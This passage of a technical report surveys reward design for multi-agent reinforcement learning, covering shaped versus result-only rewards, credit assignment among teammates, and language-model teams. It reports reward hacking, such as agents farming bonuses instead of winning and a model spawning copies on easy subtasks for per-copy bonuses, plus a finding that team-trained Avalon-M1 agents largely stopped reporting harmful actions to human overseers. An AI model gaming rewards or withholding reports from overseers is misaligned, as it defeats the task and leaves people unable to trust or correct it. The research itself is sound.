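| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The total is 2 in every row. The sacrifice brings the dying hero a positive reward only if τ is above about 0.71.

In short training runs with different values of team spirit (τ), selfish heroes (τ = 0) learned fastest up to a skill rating of about 125, while heroes with τ = 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 soonest. (The version that beat OG had a rating of 254.) Selfishness probably helped early because a hero has to learn to fight before it can usefully coordinate with others. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later, since it matches the team's real goal, but these runs were too short to test that.

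OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in two months. Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five when its team spirit had reached only 0.8, so full reward sharing was not necessary to reach that level of play.

Rerun got worse when it could buy Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. Incomplete reward sharing may be the cause. The first agent could buy the item only after its team spirit had reached 1. The researchers suspect that with less sharing, the item made each hero's reward too variable to predict.

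### Training on the result alone

In a small side experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded only for the result of the game. They measured its skill with TrueSkill, on a scale where a random player is rated 0 and a player rated 8.3 points above an opponent wins about 80% of games. A scripted bot that beats beginners but not experienced amateurs is rated about 100. To the researchers' surprise, the agent reached 155, so it would beat the bot almost every time.

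The agent rewarded only for the result learned far more slowly than the agent with bonuses. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, as one would expect if credit for a win reaches the last few minutes first. The two agents differed in discount factor as well as reward. The result-only agent had a horizon of one hour, compared with 180 seconds for the other, because a win would otherwise have been discounted to almost nothing for most of the game.

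OpenAI never trained an agent at full scale with rewards only for the game's result. The experiment therefore shows that the bonuses greatly reduced the training needed, but not whether the final agent would have been better or worse without them.

### When bonuses and winning come apart

At one stage of the project, all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes between the bases and fought anyone who came near. This earned more reward in the short term, but the team lost the resources in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and subtracting 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent in the wrong lane. That is 9 per minute before the time adjustment, nearly twice the reward for winning. A later test without the lane assignments went about as well, so the penalty may have been unnecessary.

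A second, accidental finding showed that two agents can earn about the same shaped reward but differ in how often they win. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member replaced 128 of its learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of games against the original, a small gain of about 35 Elo points, but its shaped reward was about the same. The researchers believe training missed the improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward. They could not explain why zero was a good value, and changing the same parameters in other random directions always made the agent worse.

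The gap was wider in a simpler strategy game, μRTS, in which players gather resources, build units and attack. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, gave their agents 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. They added 1 for each resource harvested, 1 for each worker produced, 1 for each valid attack and 4 for each combat unit. They note that agents can gain more from these bonuses than from winning outright. For example, consider two games, ignoring discounting:

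| | Quick win | Long defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Resources harvested | 3 | 10 |
| Workers produced | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks | 5 | 10 |
| Combat units | 0 | 5 (worth 20) |
| Result | +10 | −10 |
| Total reward | 20 | 30 |

Huang and colleagues ran each training set-up four times with different random seeds. The runs usually ended with similar shaped returns, but their win-loss returns could differ drastically. Agents that used one of two methods for commanding units harvested more and built more units than agents that used the other. This earned them much more shaped reward, but they did not win much more often.

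After about 60 hours of training on one GPU, the best agent still won 91% of its games against 13 other bots and had a winning record against each. It did so well partly because Huang and colleagues tracked the win-loss reward separately and used it to choose which trained agents to keep. If they had chosen by shaped reward, they could easily have picked a worse player.

Language-model agents can exploit bonuses in the same way. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model that can hand parts of a task to copies of itself. When the model received a bonus for each copy that succeeded, it launched many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Rewarding each copy for its own task still helped, giving a score of 0.89 on a text-based crafting task, compared with 0.79 when every copy received only the reward for the overall result.

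### Keeping the result in proportion

A designer can limit the damage by capping the total bonus. Suppose a win is worth G more than a loss, and the bonuses in one game total between 0 and B. Ignoring draws and discounting, a policy that wins with probability p and collects b in bonuses on average earns Gp + b, plus a constant. Switching to a policy that wins less often can add at most B in bonuses, so against fixed opponents, the best policy under this reward has a win probability at most B/G below the highest achievable. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and bonuses capped at 0.1, that is five percentage points. Only the length of the game limits the μRTS bonuses, so this bound offers no protection there.

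*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a different condition for a two-player combat game in which standard algorithms could not learn from wins and losses alone. Its reward combines damage dealt, damage received and the result, and the condition is that a policy that wins more often than another should also earn more reward on average. Designers can check this by playing trained agents against each other. Users can also set how aggressive the agent is by changing the reward's weights, but this is consistent with the condition only while aggressive and cautious styles win about equally often.

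A much larger reward for winning could keep the bonuses from outweighing the result, but Huang and colleagues avoided this because, anecdotally, large rewards make agents learn worse. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policies are best, but it affects the learning algorithm. If a critic starts by predicting 0 and the true return is 1,000 instead of 1, its squared error is a million times larger, so its updates can be far too big.

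*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game, with a standard actor-critic algorithm and with a version that adds PopArt, a method that keeps the critic's targets on a steady scale. The table gives their scores after correcting for the multiplier:

| Rewards multiplied by | Standard algorithm | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
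| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Normalisation rescued the agent from rewards that were too large but not from rewards that were too small.

PPO programs commonly divide rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return, and OpenAI Five also normalised its rewards by a running standard deviation. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that reward normalisation helped a simple policy-gradient method when its critic had 1 or 10 training steps per round, but made no significant difference when it had 100. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from making the critic easier to train.

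*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) also subtracts the average return before dividing. It proves that ordinary policy-gradient learning then gives the same result if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to each. The result for added constants holds only if every episode has the same length. If lengths vary, adding a positive constant to each step's reward favours longer games.

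None of this corrects the balance between winning and bonuses, because dividing everything by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged. Normalising each part separately does change them. Suppose the result contributes a standard deviation of 10 to the return and the bonuses independently contribute 20. Dividing the total by its own standard deviation, about 22.4, leaves contributions of 0.45 and 0.89, still one to two. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation makes both 1, which doubles the relative weight of winning even if the designer didn't intend it. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids this by using a single divisor for all the parts. A designer who wants a different balance has to change the weights, by hand or with one of the automatic methods for finding them.

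### Fading the bonuses out

Bonuses are most useful before the agent can win, so a designer can remove them once it can. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that wrestled, raced and took penalty kicks. At each step t, the reward was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R,

where sₜ is a reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and R is the result, which counts only on the last step. In most games R was 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0, usually over the first 10–15% of training, and the agents spent the rest learning from results alone.

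For comparison, other agents received the sum of both rewards throughout training. The sumo wrestlers among them learned to stand and move to the middle of the ring, but did little else. A humanoid received a reward of 5 for each step it stayed upright, so standing for 200 steps earned as much as a win, before other deductions. In the penalty game, the goalkeepers learned to stay on their feet but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting. Agents trained with fading rewards clearly beat those trained with permanent ones. The permanent rewards also slowed training.

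Bansal and colleagues kept two bonuses permanently. A goalkeeper that made a save received an extra 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. They found this made the defending look more realistic. Touching the ball and staying upright were part of what the designers wanted, so they had no reason to fade out the bonuses.

Recent papers still use fading. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), two agents run a kitchen and share a reward for each dish delivered. Each agent also receives its own bonuses for steps such as cooking and washing up, and these bonuses fade towards zero. *AtomicRL* (2026) fades the extra rewards for a robot that handles objects. It found that these rewards speed up learning when the robot rarely succeeds, but may later draw it towards small local gains.

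It is less clear how quickly to fade the bonuses. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains robots first on a basic reward and then on the full one. It notes that a sudden switch can upset the agent's value estimates and destabilise its policy, while a very slow one wastes computing time. Huynh and colleagues avoided a fixed schedule for their Pommerman agent by tying the weight of its bonuses to how many enemies it killed.

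Even a well-timed schedule for removing the bonuses cannot undo everything the agents learned from them. If the original game has several equilibria, the bonuses can lead the agents to one of the worse ones, and the agents may stay there after the bonuses are gone.

### Separate policies for separate rewards

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) keeps the rewards separate. In its method, MATE, each agent learns one policy for each auxiliary reward and another for the real reward. At every step, a controller chooses which policy acts. The controller is trained only on the real reward, so it isn't rewarded for using a policy that collects bonuses but doesn't help the team win.

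Each policy learns from the experience of all the policies. This matters when wins are rare, because a policy trained on bonuses may win occasionally, and the policy for the real reward can learn from those wins before it can win itself. PPO normally learns only from the current policy's own actions, so Yang and colleagues added a correction for using the other policies' experience. They also show that with tabular Q-learning, the method converges to the best policy for the real reward.

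They tested it on a StarCraft battle between two groups of three marines. The real reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the auxiliary reward was for damage to enemies. An agent that cares only about damage doesn't protect itself, and wins about half the time. The researchers compared MATE with six alternatives:

| Training reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Result only | Too sparse to learn a good policy |
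| Damage only | Wins about half its games |
| Result and damage added together, with or without tuned weights | Wins about half its games |
| Damage first, then a switch to the result halfway | Learning can become unstable |
| IRAT (two policies per agent, kept close to each other) | Wins nearly every game |
| MATE | Wins nearly every game |

In this case, bonuses clearly limited what agents could achieve, since the agents with combined rewards stayed near 50% when nearly 100% was possible. However, the evidence comes from one small battle, and IRAT, an earlier method, did as well as MATE. MATE also needs two more policies per agent than there are auxiliary rewards. With a reward table as long as OpenAI Five's, each agent would need more than 20 policies if every entry had its own, though a designer could group entries.

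### Speed against fidelity

The most recent controlled comparison of shaped and result-only training in a full-length game comes from Straka and colleagues, whose shaped Generals.io agents had a lead that narrowed between the first and second day of training. They used a potential, not event bonuses. It compares the two players' armies (a and a′) and territory (l and l′):

Φ = 0.3 × clip(log(a/a′)/log 1.6) + 0.3 × clip(log(l/l′)/log 1.3)

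The clip function keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. An army 20% larger than the opponent's adds about 0.12, and one 60% larger adds the maximum of 0.3. The potential returns to zero when the game ends, as the guarantee requires.

The average lead hides large differences over time and between runs. For the first 1,500 rounds of training, the shaped agents were slightly behind. They led in all four pairs of runs from round 2,500 to round 6,000. By round 10,000, after 48 hours, two pairs were level, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. Four pairs are too few to say whether the remaining lead would disappear with more training.

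An earlier agent for the same game shows how the answer depends on computing power. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained this agent in 36 hours on one GPU, starting from human games and using potential-based shaping. Without the shaping, self-play produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games. The 2026 agent, trained on results alone with far more computing power, beat the shaped agent 22 games to 1, and its one loss was due to a connection failure. The two agents differ in much more than their rewards, but the newer one became far stronger without shaping.

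The simpler reward did better in one drone racing study, without such a difference in scale. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained against each other on a sparse competitive reward won 91% of simulated races on average against three other kinds of agent. Adding a reward for competing to a dense reward did not help and often led to more defeats, perhaps because the two were hard to balance. When drones trained alone, the sparse reward seldom beat the dense one. The opponent therefore seems to matter as much as the reward, since it provides feedback that would otherwise have to come from bonuses.

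*Tev* (2026) compares potential-based shaping with rewards that the agent keeps, using language-model agents on long tasks. Potential-based shaping raised the success rate by four percentage points over a reward for the result alone. When the potential itself was added to the reward at every step, agents worked for longer, and more of them filled the context window before submitting an answer. That version also ignored all later rewards (γ = 0), so the two versions differed in more than how they added the potential. Still, a designer who can express progress as a potential can give agents similar early guidance without rewarding them for delaying the finish. Event bonuses make more sense when progress is hard to score but useful events are easy to list, as in Dota 2 in 2018, and when the designer can check the win rate throughout training.

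## Dividing a team's reward among its members

When a team earns a reward, the designer has to decide how much each agent receives. A shared reward keeps any agent from gaining at the team's expense, but it doesn't show what each one contributed. Rewarding agents for their own results makes their contributions much clearer but can set teammates against each other. For example, two resource gatherers may each rush for the items nearest the other. OpenAI Five used a setting called "team spirit" to mix shared and individual rewards in a chosen proportion. Many other methods try to estimate each agent's contribution.

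### How teammates add noise

Suppose each of n agents adds an amount to the team's reward that varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1. One agent is comparing two actions, and the better one adds 0.5 more on average. If the agent receives the whole team's reward and tries each action m times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2n/m). For the 0.5 to be twice the standard error, m has to be 32n:

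| Agents | Standard deviation of the team's reward | Tries needed per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 160 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 640 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,200 |

Paying the average contribution instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks the 0.5 as much as it shrinks the noise.

*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in policy-gradient methods. When an agent's update uses the advantage of the joint action, the part due to its teammates acts as noise. A follow-up, *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the variance of the update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. That fits the table, where contributions are independent. If contributions rise and fall together, as when the team meets a strong opponent,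 the variance can grow with the square of the team's size. A critic that detects the strong opponent can predict much of this shared part and subtract it.

### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Sunehag and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the lazy agent problem. One agent learns a useful policy, and a second stops learning because its exploration hinders the first and lowers the team's reward.

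Suppose robot A has learned to deliver 8 parcels per episode through a narrow aisle, while robot B still moves at random. B delivers 1 parcel but blocks the aisle so often that A delivers only 6. The team earns 7 when B moves about and 8 when it stands still, so B learns to stand still. With practice, B might have brought the total to 14. This is the same kind of failure as when the Pommerman agents stopped placing bombs.

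An individual reward would keep B moving, because B would get 1 for its delivery and nothing for standing still. But if B never improved, it would continue to earn rewards for getting in A's way.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward (2001) pays an agent the amount by which the team's reward would change if that agent had not acted:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team's reward, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same without agent i's action.

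For example, three robots are searching a building. Finding what is in room 1 is worth 6, room 2 is worth 4 and room 3 is worth 3, and a second robot in the same room adds nothing. A and B are both in room 1 and C is in room 2. A could move to room 3 instead:

| | A stays in room 1 | A moves to room 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Team's reward G | 10 | 13 |
| Value of A's own room | 6 | 3 |
| Difference reward for A | 10 − 10 = 0 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
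| Difference reward for B | 10 − 10 = 0 | 13 − 7 = 6 |
| Difference reward for C | 10 − 6 = 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 |

If each robot is rewarded for the value of its own room, A loses 3 by moving, although the team gains 3. With the difference reward, A also gains 3. Because G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what agent i does, any change in i's action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Each agent therefore has the same best responses as under the shared reward, so the game keeps the same Nash equilibria.

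The subtraction also removes noise. If the team's reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, as in the first example, the teammates' contributions cancel, and an agent needs 32 tries per action whatever the size of the team.

Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's reward, so they don't divide it. While A and B share room 1, the three rewards total only 4 of the team's 10, because removing either A or B alone would not lower the team's reward. The total can also exceed the team's reward, as when two robots are both needed to push a box out of a room and each gets credit for the whole delivery.

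Difference rewards also don't fix every lazy agent. In the parcel example, B's difference reward is 7 − 8 = −1 for moving and 0 for standing still, so B still learns to stand still, even with clear information about its contribution. Difference rewards help when noise hides an agent's effect on the team, but not when the agent's early attempts actually lower the team's reward, because the action that is best for the shared reward at that moment is also best for the difference reward.

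The practical difficulty is computing G(z₋ᵢ), which depends on events that did not happen. This takes one line of arithmetic in the room search, but in a football match it would require replaying the rest of the game without each player in turn.

### Learning the missing comparison

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), replaces the replay with a prediction. It trains a centralised critic to estimate the team's return Q for any joint action. To judge agent i's action, it keeps the teammates' actions fixed and subtracts the average estimate over everything agent i might have done:

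Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. Suppose A chooses between rooms 1 and 3 with equal probability while B is in room 1 and C in room 2. An accurate critic predicts 10 for room 1 and 13 for room 3, an average of 11.5, so A's update counts room 1 as −1.5 and room 3 as +1.5. Like the subtracted term in a difference reward, the average doesn't depend on the action A took, so it doesn't bias the update. But the critic's predictions must be accurate even for actions the agents didn't take, which is hard to achieve when rewards are rare.

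Value decomposition comes at the question from the other side. A value decomposition network (VDN), the method Sunehag and colleagues proposed against lazy agents, assumes that the team's value is a sum of one learned value per agent:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

The network learns only from the team's reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest individual value. QMIX (Rashid and colleagues, 2018) can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value.

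Both assumptions fail in ordinary situations. Suppose there are only robots A and B and rooms 1 and 3. The team earns 6 if both go to room 1, 9 if they split up and 3 if both go to room 3. If they have tried all four combinations equally often, the closest sum of one value per robot gives these outcomes values of 8.25, 6.75 and 5.25. A VDN fitted to that experience would send both robots to room 1, where they earn 6 instead of 9. QMIX can't represent the true rewards either, because it requires A's ranking of the rooms to be the same wherever B goes. It may still choose correctly, since it only has to identify the best combination.

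*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar objection to using QMIX for teams of language models, where the effect of a message depends heavily on context. For example, a hint that helps one solver may mislead another.

It is also unclear how often a team's reward needs to be divided among its members. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent PPO agents with shared parameters, trained on the team's reward alone, matched methods built for credit assignment on the same StarCraft battles. But the standard reward in those battles is dense, so agents find out fairly quickly whether an action helped.

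### Splitting a late reward over agents and steps

If the only reward comes at the end, an agent has to work out which of its many actions mattered as well as which agent was responsible. TAR² tries to answer both questions together. A neural network looks at the whole episode, including how it ended, and gives each time step a share of the final reward R. It then splits each step's share among the agents:

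rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the episode) × R

The steps' shares add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares within each step. If the team's reward R is 10, a step with a 30% share is worth 3, and an agent responsible for half of that step gets 1.5.

Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three small StarCraft-style battles and three Google Research Football tasks. In all six, it earned more reward than three earlier redistribution methods, including the simplest, which spreads the final reward evenly. In football it matched or beat hand-designed rewards given at every step. The tests were a little easier than they sound because the researchers delayed the rewards by adding up the environment's ordinary dense rewards and giving the total at the end, so even a lost battle earned a score for partial success. They report reward rather than wins.

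The paper's proof that TAR² is a form of potential-based shaping, and so preserves the optimal policies, is invalid. The proof takes γ = 1 and defines an agent's potential at step t as R times the share the agent has accumulated by then. The change in this potential from one step to the next equals the agent's extra reward. But a potential may depend only on the state, and this one depends on R, which the agents' later actions determine. The terms telescope to the agent's whole share of the final reward, whereas with a true potential they would telescope to a constant.

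A small example shows what can go wrong. In the version that the proof covers, each agent receives the team's reward plus its own share:

| Plan | Team's reward | Agent's share | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a teammate | 10 | 20% | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Take the lead | 9 | 50% | 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 |

The agent prefers the plan that is worse for the team. The guarantee would hold if the agent's share were the same in every episode, because its total would then be a fixed multiple of the team's reward. But the method is designed to give larger shares to agents that contribute more, so an agent's share can vary between episodes. The claim that TAR² never changes the direction of an agent's policy gradient has the same gap, because it treats a factor that varies from episode to episode as a constant.

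The damage is limited in this version if rewards are never negative. An agent's total is then between one and two times the team's reward, so if its teammates' policies are fixed, the policy that maximises its total earns the team at least half of the best possible reward. This guarantee is much weaker than the one in the paper.

### Learning from both kinds of reward

Individual Reward Assisted learning (IRAT), the method that won nearly every game in the three-marine StarCraft battle, keeps the team's reward and the individual rewards separate by training two policies for each agent. The individual policy learns from the agent's own frequent rewards and chooses all the actions during training. The team policy learns from the same experience but uses only the team's reward, with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions.

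A penalty on the difference between an agent's individual policy and its team policy keeps the two similar. Early in training, it mainly pulls the team policy towards the individual one, which has at least learned some useful behaviour. Later, it pulls the individual policy towards the team one, so the agent explores where the team earns more reward. After training, the agent uses only the team policy.

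Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested IRAT with individual rewards of varying quality. In one task, five predators chasing prey earned individual rewards for approaching and touching it, but the team scored only when at least two predators touched the same prey. The individual rewards were useful in this task, and IRAT did better than training on them alone.

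In another task, four agents had to find two landmarks, and a landmark counted only if at least two agents reached it together. Each agent lost reward in proportion to its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. Once the agents found one landmark, they were penalized for their distance from the other, so they lost less reward by hovering near the first without finding it. Agents trained with most of the other methods found one landmark per episode, while those trained with IRAT went on to earn higher team rewards.

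A third task put the team and individual rewards in conflict. Three agents had to reach a target at the same moment, and the individual reward penalised collisions, but the target was so small that they couldn't all reach it without colliding. Adding the two rewards together would still penalise the agents for the collisions that success required. Agents trained with IRAT earned far more team reward than those trained with the alternatives, and they collided more.

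The football results are less one-sided. In a half-court game with five players a side, the team's reward was 1 for a goal, and the individual rewards covered position, passing, shooting and keeping the ball. IRAT was scoring about six goals per 3,000 steps after 5 million steps of training, while every other method needed at least 20 million to reach that rate. Agents trained on the team's reward alone had caught up by the end of training, at 50 million steps, but those trained on the sum of both rewards never did. Agents trained only on individual rewards got worse after about 15 million steps because they found ways to earn those rewards without scoring. None of the methods produced a team that passed often, despite the reward for passing, because dribbling into the box was enough to beat the built-in opponent.

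### When the agents have interests of their own

So far the agents have all been on one team. When their interests differ, a designer can still make each agent care about the others by including their rewards in its own. Let w be the weight an agent gives to its partner:

training reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. Against a cooperator, defecting is now worth −5w and cooperating −1, so cooperating is better if w is above 0.2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5(1 − w) and defecting −3, so cooperating is better if w is above 0.4. Below 0.2, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Between 0.2 and 0.4, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and above 0.4 it is the only one. This reward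 changes the equilibria, unlike the potentials that Babes and colleagues used in 2008.

It also helps in the Stag Hunt, where each robot had to be two-thirds sure that its partner would go to the heavy box before the box was worth trying. Let p be the probability that the partner goes to the box. With w = 0.5, going to the box has an expected value of 1.5 + 2.5p and taking a parcel has an expected value of 2 − 0.5p, so the box is better once p exceeds one sixth. Robots that start out acting at random are already well above that threshold.

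Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, took a different approach and penalised inequality:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far i is ahead)

Each gap is an average over the other agents. The α term works like envy, penalizing an agent for earning less than others, and the β term works like guilt, penalizing it for earning more. Agents rarely receive rewards at the same step, so the gaps are computed from running averages. In a game where someone had to clean a river before apples would grow, guilt led agents to do their share of the cleaning. In a game where overharvesting destroyed the apples, envy helped by making agents willing to punish. For example, if an agent with α = 0.5 is 10 behind another, it can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce the other's by 5. This cuts the gap to 6, so the agent's training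 reward rises from −5 to −1 − 3 = −4. Without the α term, punishing would lower its training reward by 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium if β is above 0.2, the same threshold as for w. Mutual defection always remains an equilibrium too, because the two defectors get equal rewards, and a player that switched to cooperating alone would earn less reward and envy the other.

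Selfish agents can exploit generous ones. With w = 0.5, an agent cooperates whatever its partner does. If the partner is selfish, it defects, and the generous agent's real reward is −5, whereas defecting would have given it −3. The problem doesn't show up in the generous agent's training reward, which is still higher for cooperating (−2.5) than for defecting (−3). The inequity-averse agent is safer here because it defects against a defector.

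*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) finds that letting agents reward each other for cooperative actions can itself lead to exploitation. If one agent collects 10 apples because another cleaned the river, and sends back just enough reward to keep it cleaning, both look cooperative even though the cleaner does nearly all the work. A designer who controls every agent can rule this out by giving them all the same preferences, but those that will meet unfamiliar agents need some way to stop cooperating.

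### Lazy language models

Researchers now train language models in teams, which has brought back some of the old problems. In a system called ReMA, a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns working on a mathematics problem, the first deciding how to approach it and the second carrying out the steps. They use the same model with different instructions and receive the same reward for the final answer.

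Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the trained reasoning agent often just copied or summarised the planner's messages, or left its turn blank. To measure this, they hid one message from the model and checked how much its prediction of the next message changed. Both agents' messages affected the prediction before training, but the reasoning agent's had much less effect afterwards. The score on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three of its 500 problems, so the change in influence is the better evidence.

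This laziness is surprising, because the agents take turns and a blank message leaves the next agent with less to work with. Zhang and colleagues trace part of it to the training formula, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn one both reach the right answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Training therefore favors behavior that shortens the conversation, such as an agent contributing nothing.

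They say the bias also favours short conversations when both fail. But the same arithmetic penalises each turn of a short failure more heavily than each turn of a long one, so their explanation works only for successes. Removing the division reduced the laziness without eliminating it. Their full method also rewards influential messages and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. It reached 78.4%, compared with 75.6% for telling the agents not to give trivial replies.

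### Replaying the conversation

A designer can often rerun a team of language models from any point. If the written record contains everything the agents read, the designer can replace one message and let the team finish from there. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this to assign credit in *The Trace Is the State*. At each decision, they sample several alternative messages, run each to the end a few times, and compare its average reward with that of the others. COMA makes the same kind of comparison, but with predicted outcomes instead of real ones.

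On a two-agent team, ranking the messages using four runs per alternative gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 runs. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. A team trained on these comparisons scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods.

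Chen and colleagues also examined a method that takes less computation, which is to delete a message and see how the team does without it. Later agents then read a conversation they would never normally see, which biases the estimate in a way that more runs can't fix. The bias is the same for every alternative message at that point in the conversation, so it doesn't affect which one looks best, for the same reason that the subtracted term in a difference reward doesn't affect an agent's choice. But it does make comparisons between agents unreliable.

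If the number of reruns per decision is fixed, the noise doesn't grow with the size of the team, but a larger team makes more decisions, so it needs more reruns. Eight reruns spread over five decisions leave fewer than two alternatives for each, which is too few to compare. Replaying also fails if something outside the record has changed, such as a website that an agent has already edited.

Comparing runs of the same task matters even when the models stay fixed. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) describes agents that improve by rewriting a library of written skills. Suppose a team solves a question 80% of the time, and a bad skill lowers this to 60%. A method that scores each run alone keeps the skill because it is present in more successes than failures. In the experiments, an earlier method rewarded a planted harmful skill in this way and ended up performing worse than it had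 at the start. Comparing several runs of each question identified every planted skill as harmful.

*How to train any multiagent systems end-to-end from AI feedback* instead uses a language model as a coach, which scores each agent's action as it happens. This gives frequent, individual feedback without any reruns, but the agents learn to take whatever actions the coach scores highly. The developers don't yet know how weak a coach can be before the method stops working.

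### One reward for nine agents

Avalon-M1 is the strongest evidence that language-model teams can be trained without assigning credit to individual agents. Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play every role in a small organisation, including a chief executive that hires up to eight specialists. They added up all the agents' rewards and used the total to reinforce or discourage everything any agent wrote. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of olympiad proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation and 23.8% alone, but on some coding tests it did worse as an organisation than alone.

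The noise remained. Each update drew on 200 to 900 groups of 16 attempts, and Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. They also penalised the chief executive for hiring too few specialists, so the model did not have to learn unaided that a team was useful. The result shows that individual credit isn't necessary for a team of nine, but they trained no version with it for comparison, so it is unclear how much it would have helped. Kimi K2.5's developers, whose system also divides work among agents, considered the problem serious enough that they trained only the agent that assigns the tasks.

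Training on a shared reward made specialists more helpful towards their own teammates, but it did not make the model cooperative in general. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered help rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But when copies of the model played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to give to a common pot, contributions peaked at 81% halfway through training and ended at about half. If players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training. In a group version of the Stag Hunt, the share of players choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and players reasoned increasingly about the risk that others would not join in.

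The agents' treatment of human overseers changed in a similar way. In three test scenarios, they almost always refused to take part in harmful actions at every stage of training, but in two of the three they largely stopped reporting the problem to a human. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded communication outside the team, but they did not test this explanation.

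### Rewards from a peer

Two models can also supply each other's rewards when nobody knows the right answers. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) train two models side by side on the same questions, and each model answers every question several times. A model gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the other model's most common answer, and 0 otherwise. The earlier method TTRL uses a model's own most common answer instead, which reinforces that answer even when it is wrong.

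Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one right answer and one wrong one, in which two models answer correctly with probabilities p_A and p_B. A model that rewards itself drifts towards the right answer if its probability of answering correctly is above 0.5, and towards the wrong one if it is below. Two models that reward each other both end up right if p_A + p_B is above 1, and both wrong if it is below. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, which sum to 1.1, the stronger model corrects the weaker one.

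The same rule can also do harm. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first model would have reached the right answer alone, but together both models settle on the wrong one. For every pair of probabilities where the exchange helps, replacing each probability p with 1 − p gives a pair where it hurts. The method therefore helps only if there are more questions where the stronger model can correct the weaker one than questions where the weaker one misleads the stronger.

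The version of Co-RL that pairs models from different families and rewords the questions for one of them raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.3%, compared with 54.9% for TTRL and 57.9% for training on the true answers. It also mattered that the two models made different mistakes. Before training, exactly one of the two was right on 29–31% of problems when they came from different families, and on 19–25% when they were copies of the same model. Pairs that agreed less after training gained more over TTRL.

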